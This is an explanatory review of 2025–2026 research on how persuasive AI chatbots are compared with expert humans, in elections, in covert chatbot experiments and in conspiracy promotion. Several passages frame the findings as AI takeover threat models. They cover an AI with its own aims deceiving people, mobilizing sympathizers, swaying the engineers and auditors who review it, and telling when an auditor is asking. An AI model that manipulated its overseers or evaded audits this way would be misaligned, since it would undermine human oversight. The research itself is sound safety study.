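Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. Their four experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI was one of several leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

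The effects below are points on a 0–100 attitude scale, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue, spent about eight hours of paid time researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and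 had a week to prepare.

Skill mattered among the humans, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as ordinary participants did. But the AI moved people about one and a half times as far as the debaters did. It was ahead on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

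A few people could beat the AI even if the average persuader does not. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and the best reached 9.9 points, four below the AI. These estimates are rough, because a debater held only about 18 conversations before coaching and the method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average. Even so, it is unlikely that many people in the sample were as good as the AI. But a sample of 275 would almost certainly miss a talent that only one person in a million has.

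### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see which of their own earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that a fact-checker could look up. Their effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 behind after it. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

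Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI's replies to the debaters' speed and length, the AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it writes rather than from a better choice of words. Whether that makes it superhuman depends on whether "the same conditions" include typing speed. An AI has no reason to type slowly, so the unrestricted comparison better indicates what it could do in text. The tie is more relevant when both sides must communicate at a human pace.

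### Why might more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it makes more checkable claims, such as what a policy costs or where it has been tried. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

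This doesn't prove that the claims are what persuaded people, because slowing the AI changed its speed, reply length and number of claims all at once. The coaching figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them, which suggests that something besides the number of claims helped the debaters persuade people.

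It is also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, they could protect themselves by learning to ignore the number, but there is no such easy defence if either of the other explanations is right.

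Other experiments give some support to the idea that information matters. In their study of 19 models, which also tested tailoring, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points on a 0–100 scale. Deep canvassing has some of the best results of any human method, but telling a model to imitate it worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The imitation may have worked worse because an AI has no experiences of its own to share in return for the other person's.

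In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the role of facts and evidence by stopping their chatbots from using them. The persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that a ban on facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. In their own experiments, with 19,145 American participants, seven models argued about immigration or the minimum wage. Telling the models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall. It nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11, and slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with how much people changed their views.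 Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, was strongly associated with larger changes, but a chatbot may be more likely to suggest one to someone who is already being persuaded.

The number of claims is thus a good explanation of the AI's lead over the debaters, but it may not apply generally. Chen and colleagues studied only two issues, both of which Americans have argued about for years. Additional facts may be less persuasive on such issues than on the 707 that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used.

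### Bigger models and better training

A more powerful model is not necessarily a much better persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds 1.6 points to its effect on the 0–100 scale. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. At the estimated rate, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to get the same gain from size alone.

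Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade. The most successful method in the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, downloadable open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to leading commercial models. When the researchers combined the best model, instructions and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed.

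These results don't look like a sudden jump in persuasive ability. The AI's effect in the contest with the debaters was about 13 points, no higher than that of the best combination a year earlier, even though the models were much more capable in other ways. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different proposals and control groups, but it suggests that persuasiveness doesn't automatically rise as fast as a model's other abilities.

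### True and false claims

Participants in the contest with the debaters were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the study of 19 models, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, who worked on the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Lying itself did not seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but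 became no more persuasive.

False claims matter more when few facts support the position being argued. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) showed in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that evidence from a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, contrary to the common view that facts don't sway believers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same method could also strengthen such beliefs. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

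| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The standard safeguards made almost no difference, but telling the AI to be accurate removed most of its power to promote conspiracy theories. This was partly because the AI sometimes started gathering true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The result fits the finding that made-up facts added no persuasive power in policy debates, where there are usually plenty of true arguments on both sides. Some of the effect remained, which shows that an AI can also mislead people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

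Costello and colleagues then tried four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, which lowered belief by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that refuses to mislead people on someone else's orders. That protects against human misuse but is less reassuring about an AI with its own aims and a reason to deceive.

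In the experiment without safeguards, a second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the effect, bringing belief to almost six points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and from someone who knew exactly what the AI had made up, which is unlikely in ordinary life. People were also more careful in public than in private. Conversations against a theory reduced the share willing to post in its favour on social media by 24 percentage points, while conversations promoting a theory did little to increase that share.

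### Voters and candidates

Presidential votes are the hardest for human campaigns to change, and they are hard for AI to change too. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. Those who supported the other candidate moved up to almost four points toward the chatbot's candidate on a 0–100 scale, while those who already agreed with the chatbot hardly moved. If the electorate is evenly split, the average shift is at most about two points, which is still more than twice the 0.8 points that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues found for an average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race.

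The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. They were larger still in Massachusetts, where a chatbot raised support for legalizing psychedelic drugs by nearly 15 points among sceptics, PsyPost reports. Human campaigns also have little effect on the choice of an American president and more on ballot measures. So whatever limits human campaigns, whether it is party loyalty or how much voters already know, seems to limit AI as well, even though AI does better than a campaign in each setting.

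In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with an older model, had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. The video in the newer experiment lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the video probably achieved more per minute of attention. The effect per minute may matter more for a persuader whose main problem is getting people's attention.

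### From opinions to actions

An AI that needs human help has to change what people do as well as what they think. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave were more generous.

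*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports how conversations with AI models affected whether people signed real petitions. The models talked with British adults for about seven minutes about causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Neither study included human persuaders for comparison, but most of the human efforts to collect signatures that the researchers reviewed had similar or smaller effects.

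The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence by itself, because with 15 data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The results for particular instructions are more convincing. In the second study, telling the AI to inform people about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points.

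Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues offer a likely explanation, which is that the AI persuaded people who had not supported the cause and mobilized people who already did. Attitudes moved most in the first group, while signatures came mainly from the second. A takeover attempt could work through either persuasion or mobilization. Mobilizing sympathizers doesn't require changing anyone's mind, so studies that measure only attitudes would not detect it.

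AI can also influence low-stakes shopping decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people choose a book. Between 22% and 61% chose a sponsored book, depending on how the system promoted it, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Like the signatures and donations, these choices don't show how people would respond to a request that might get them fired.

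### How long do the effects last?

In the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 people answered again in September 2026, after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

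Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If it kept shrinking by about 60% a month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but in the later study about 15% of the AI's effect did. The two studies used different models and issues, so comparing them shows only the general shape of the decline.

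The remaining two-point effect is modest, but it came from a single conversation. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect at its original level, add to it, or have less influence each time. This matters a great deal for an AI that people use every day. The eight-week covert experiment is a reason not to assume that frequent contact is enough.

### Voice and video

Nearly all the comparisons with skilled humans used text, where the AI's speed helps it most. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people usually speak at around 150, so a human could make several times as many points aloud. An AI would need about two minutes to speak a 294-word reply. If the AI leads because it makes more claims, its lead should be smaller in spoken conversation.

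Recent voice experiments haven't directly tested whether AI can out-persuade the best humans. In one late-2026 study, AI callers argued about politics by phone with 4,300 American adults. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls* that whether the AI sounded male or female made no meaningful difference overall. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a university summary, adds that female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. The study compared AI voices only with one another, so it can't show whether a human caller would have done better.

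*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also used spoken conversations. They shifted opinions by up to about one point on a scale from −5 to 5 when the AI was instructed to persuade, and they shifted opinions even when it had no such instructions. An ordinary assistant could therefore influence people even if nobody intended to use it for persuasion.

The most relevant comparison with human voices comes from fraud. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, tested scam phone calls in a survey experiment with 4,100 people. According to their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, some of the six AI voice models did about as well as human callers, and sometimes better. For the most successful calls, 36% of participants said they would or might comply. Scam calls test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction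 about acts against self-interest more closely than charity donations do. The rough tie between AI and human callers is consistent with that prediction, but participants only said whether they might comply, which is different from sending money.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent experiments suggesting that humans would gain only a small advantage from video, which lets them show warmth and build rapport. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and careful, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

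### Who were the best humans?

The claim that AI beats the best humans applies to two strangers typing to each other about a public policy for a few minutes, when one of them is paid to take part. Rules against pasting in prepared text or typing before their partner had replied probably also slowed the humans somewhat, and the canvassers had no practice conversations on the platform. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

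The studies also didn't test persuaders whom the participants already knew. A doctor, close friend or trusted colleague has an established reputation, and a few words from such a person may outweigh 37 claims from a stranger. An AI that has advised someone for years would also no longer be a stranger, and researchers have not measured how persuasive it would be.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI may do little to protect people from persuasion. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), but many still shifted their views. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, described in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations reduced those beliefs whether participants thought their partner was a human or an AI. Suspicion about motives protects people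 more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased, which fits Mercier's view that people check whether a speaker is on their side.

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. That is the experiments' most serious weakness as evidence about voters, who can ignore a chatbot or close the window. It matters less for evidence about people whose job is to read what an AI writes, such as an engineer reviewing its work or an auditor questioning it about its behaviour. They too are paid for their attention, they often communicate with the AI by text, and they can't easily check dozens of claims as they read. But they have more expertise than a survey participant, colleagues to consult and a reason to be suspicious, and none of these experiments tested an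 AI on someone with those advantages.

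## Does AI's advantage survive outside experiments?

Outside surveys, people aren't paid to listen to a chatbot's arguments. An AI persuader could hide its arguments in conversations that people start for their own reasons, or contact strangers and hope they reply. Velez and colleagues tested hidden arguments in a field experiment, and American campaigns sent millions of texts in 2026 inviting voters to chat with an AI.

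### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and most of the other features of a commercial assistant. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the service through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three conditions: (1) eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on basic income, (2) eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, or (3) eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot followed by one open conversation.

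The chatbot's secret instructions allowed it to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose basic income because it is relevant to many everyday subjects and few Americans have firm views on it. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

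Even with these advantages, the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised that share of users to 60% by the end.

The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. It was barely significant on the preregistered one-sided test, and its 95% confidence interval touches zero. The top of that interval, 0.069, is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

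Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people with whom the chatbot argued its assigned side, so the message itself was weak. A typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

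Forgetting may have played a part. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. But people chose when to chat and what to chat about, so this comparison isn't randomized.

A chatbot's hidden agenda can work better when the whole conversation is about the subject of that agenda. In a pilot on the same service, researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half got a version secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got a version instructed to be balanced. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and close to zero after nine weeks.

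### What users noticed

Users of the covert chatbot felt slightly more strongly than others that it was biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not use it any less during the eight weeks or report trusting it less. The open conversation had about twelve times as large an effect on how strongly people felt that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

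Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly. To have more influence, its chatbot would need to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, and either would make the bias easier to notice. The bias was obvious in May 2025, for example, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Auditors could catch subtler changes by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and comparing its answers. This would work less well if the AI had its own aims and could tell when an auditor was asking.

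The experiment could overstate or understate AI's persuasive effect outside it. Payments and suggested topics probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would, and Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a subject that divides the parties. But a chatbot that was less restrained, or trained to persuade rather than just instructed to, might have had a larger effect. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive messages. They had used the service for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that someone has relied on for years. Those who already trusted the service moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

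### The price of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of getting people into a persuasive conversation. In their survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about five remained five weeks later. They then used Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the lasting effect on that person.

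| Method | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect assumed, percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta invitations | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta invitations offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version gives nearly the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75. The chatbot's apparent advantage comes from Chen and colleagues' assumption that an advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect in real life, because people pay less attention at home. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, which would reduce the price of a vote won by advertising to about $7.

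Field evidence suggests that $7 per vote is too low. Television advertising costs about $200 per vote by the estimate that Hewitt and colleagues used, and the Facebook experiment by Allcott and colleagues rules out a cost below about $33. It is therefore reasonable to discount the survey effects of advertisements heavily, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they apply no discount to the chatbot. If its real-life effect were 14% of its survey effect, a vote would cost roughly $340 to $530. The right discount is probably smaller than for an advertisement, since someone who clicks on an invitation and starts typing has chosen to pay attention, though the people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants did.

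Finding enough people is a separate problem. Of 8,253 people who saw the invitation offering $1, only 73, or about 0.9%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot would gain 57,000 votes if half of all American adults saw the invitation and responded at that rate. The estimate may be too high, because people tend to respond more often to a university than to other organizations. A model twice as persuasive would halve the cost per vote, but no more people would click on the invitation.

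### The case that attention is the bottleneck

Two essays from late 2026 build a general argument on this difficulty. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuasiveness is "easy" compared with getting someone's attention (Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). He thinks several such bottlenecks will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including good uses such as helping people quit smoking or give up harmful conspiracy theories.

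Tadepalli goes further, arguing that experiments test persuasion where it is unusually easy, though he accepts that AI beats expert humans in them. The participants have agreed to listen, and he suspects that people willing to do so don't hold their views very strongly. He reasons that if AI were just as persuasive elsewhere, we should see the results by now in elections and on social media, because any campaign or intelligence agency can use the technology, but he finds almost none. His claim covers only direct communication, so he leaves open whether an AI could influence people by controlling what a social media platform recommends to them.

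### Texting a million voters

For the midterms, the elections for Congress held halfway through a president's term, campaigns loaded AI chatbots with approved material and had them answer voters by text. One candidate who used them was Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), that he was "personally pretty against AI".

Few voters replied. Tadepalli reports that one campaign got a response from 1.7% of the people it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate in the April election texted more than 1.1 million voters and got just over 10,000 replies, about 0.9%. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner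 at the texting firm Vector Political gave a higher response rate of 5% to 10%, but also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per 100 texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texted each person several times.

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% of them, or 17,000, reply. Multiplying that share by the effect on those who reply estimates the average effect on everyone texted. This assumes that every reply leads to a full conversation, that these voters are as persuadable as survey participants, and that the effect lasts until they vote. It also assumes that the text has no effect on anyone who ignores it and that no opponent does the same thing.

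| Effect on those who reply | Percentage points of support among those who reply | Average effect on everyone texted | Votes gained per million texted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like AI conversations about presidential candidates | 2 | 0.03 | 340 |
| Like the open conversation about basic income | 21 | 0.36 | 3,570 |
| Everyone who replies is won over | 100 | 1.7 | 17,000 |

The two points in the first row come from the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues and are measured on a 0–100 attitude scale, so treating them as vote share is a further assumption. Most of the assumptions favour the chatbot. If we count only voters who stayed for an hour as having had a full conversation, the first row falls to between 34 and 68 votes. That standard is probably too strict, since conversations in the experiments typically lasted minutes.

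The last row shows that even an AI that convinced everyone who replied would gain less than two percentage points, because so few people reply. A more enticing opening text might bring more replies, but NPR reports that a human almost always writes it and the AI takes over once someone answers.

Texts can also affect people who never reply. In the 2018 midterms, campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 more voters per million, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. A campaign might therefore gain more votes by sending simple reminders to its own supporters than by having an AI argue about the candidates.

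### What the Republicans' defeat shows

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements (Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Tadepalli says that campaigns themselves admitted the advertisements weren't very effective, and points out that the Republicans lost badly.

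He also makes an argument based on polls. If AI messages had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans, who used them most, should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is better evidence than the Republicans' defeat alone, because the polls already reflected much of what made them unpopular.

It is still weak evidence, partly because the spending was not randomly assigned. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans bet on AI to defend congressional majorities that were already in danger. A party that expects trouble may both spend more and lose more. Comparing the results with the final polls reduces this problem, but it can only reveal a late swing. Campaigns had already spent $137 million two weeks before the election, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns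 have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), and any votes they had won by then would already have been in the final polls.

Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Supporters of one party may be less willing to answer, or pollsters may misjudge who will turn out. An error of four points could easily hide the effect of AI advertising. If the advertisements won votes at the $200 each estimated for television, and Republicans did 90% of the spending, their advantage of about $150 million would have gained them about 750,000 net votes. That is about 0.7 percentage points if 110 million people voted, roughly as many as in 2022. Polls that underestimated Democratic support by four points could therefore have underestimated it by nearly five without the advertisements. The effect would be larger where the money was concentrated.

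More fundamentally, the result is very weak evidence about AI in conversation, which is where AI outperforms people in experiments. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counts any advertisement that a campaign generated or enhanced with AI tools. Such an advertisement can be cheaper to make, but it still sends everyone the same message and can't answer an objection. The result is still good evidence against the fear that AI-made advertising would swing elections by ten points.

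### Covert influence operations

Governments that secretly try to influence foreign opinion have had little visible success with AI either. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads, so none had reached a substantial real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also doubts the influence of hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found arguing against limits on chip exports. He thinks few people change their minds because of a post from an unknown account, though he gives no measurement of the accounts' effect.

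Simon and Altay (2025) similarly conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects many people predicted generative AI would have on the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

This evidence is old by the standards of AI, and models have become much more persuasive since 2024. That may not matter much, because the operations failed to find an audience, and better arguments don't help if nobody reads them. A larger problem is that OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. A successful operation might look like ordinary public opinion, and OpenAI would have nothing to detect if the operation ran on a downloadable model.

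### When people start the conversation

In all these failures, the persuaders had to find an audience, which a chatbot doesn't have to do when people come to it with questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude how she could help stop a Republican from reaching the final round of a mayoral election. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent instead of another candidate, a city council member. The newspaper suggests that the midterms may be the first American elections in which a meaningful number of voters used AI.

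That number is still small. In a survey of 1,892 people in May 2026, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for talking to friends, family or colleagues (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about a month before the midterms. About 0.5% of those conversations were about elections or voting, and only 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote.

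Even a small share of chatbot use can amount to many conversations. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If each user had one conversation a day, and the share about elections matched that of American Claude users before the midterms, about 600,000 conversations a day would be about elections. Vector Political's texts had led to no more than 30,000 conversations in total by the summer. This is only a rough illustration, because most of the chatbots' users live outside the United States and their number has changed since. The company that runs a chatbot could slant these conversations, as could an AI with its own aims, but a campaign couldn't take them over.

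Campaigns are looking for indirect ways to reach voters through AI. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* recommends that they publish clearer material about their candidates' positions, since chatbots draw on campaign websites and often cite YouTube clips. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have a larger effect than the instructions they tested. Axios reports that one Republican operative expects AI agents to start phoning voters, although people can ignore a call as easily as a text.

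More use of AI won't necessarily bring more persuasion, because the effect depends on how often people ask about the subject on which the persuader wants to change their minds. Participants in the covert experiment talked to their chatbot often, but most of their conversations had nothing to do with basic income. Velez and colleagues also expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually interested in it, and such people's views are typically the hardest to change. Someone who asks for advice on how to vote may be more open to influence, since they probably haven't decided yet.

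## How did the most successful demagogues gain power?

A chatbot that argues for a candidate has trouble finding people who will listen, but a few political leaders have attracted millions of listeners and gone on to rule their countries. People who worry about AI takeover sometimes cite these leaders as proof that talk can win power, and their usual example is Adolf Hitler. His party got under 3% of the vote in May 1928, and less than five years later he governed Germany. If his speeches caused that rise, the small average effects of leaflets and advertisements are a poor guide to what the best persuaders can achieve.

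### Hitler's speeches

The German authorities took Hitler's speeches seriously. Bavaria banned him from speaking in public in March 1925, soon after his release from prison, and many other regional governments did the same. Bavaria lifted its ban two years later. Between then and March 1933 he made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, estimated how many votes Hitler's campaign appearances won. They chose Hitler because a campaign effect should be easier to find in his case than in almost any other. He campaigned far more than his rivals, contemporaries considered him a masterful speaker, and he used loudspeakers and later an aeroplane to reach more people.

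Hitler chose where to speak, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he didn't would be misleading. For example, he favoured populous areas, where the Nazis tended to do worse. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each county was to get a visit, given its size, earlier election results, the strength of the local party and several other characteristics. They paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, leaving out the visited county's close neighbours in case the effect had spread there. Then they compared how much the Nazi vote changed in the two counties from one election to the next.

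Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were smaller than one percentage point of eligible voters, and hardly any were statistically significant. Between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi party made its largest gains, the estimated effect on its vote was negative. The largest effect was on turnout in 1930, which fell by 2.4 points where Hitler had spoken. The lower turnout seems to have hurt the Communists most, so Nazi violence around the speeches may have kept some Communist supporters at home.

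Hitler's speeches won him votes in the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and took no part in it, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. The speeches gained him one to two points in the areas where he spoke, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, but he still lost. They may have helped in this election because the vote came before their effect could fade, but when Selb and Munzert looked only at speeches from the last weeks before each election, the results were inconclusive.

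A speech can have a large effect on its audience but a small effect on the county's vote. For example, if a county has 90,000 eligible voters and 10,000 of them hear a speech that wins over 900, the speaker has converted 9% of the audience but moved the county's vote by only one point. The study usually couldn't distinguish an effect of about that size from zero. Hitler may have been very persuasive to the people who heard him speak, but there were too few of them to change a county's vote much, and many presumably supported him already.

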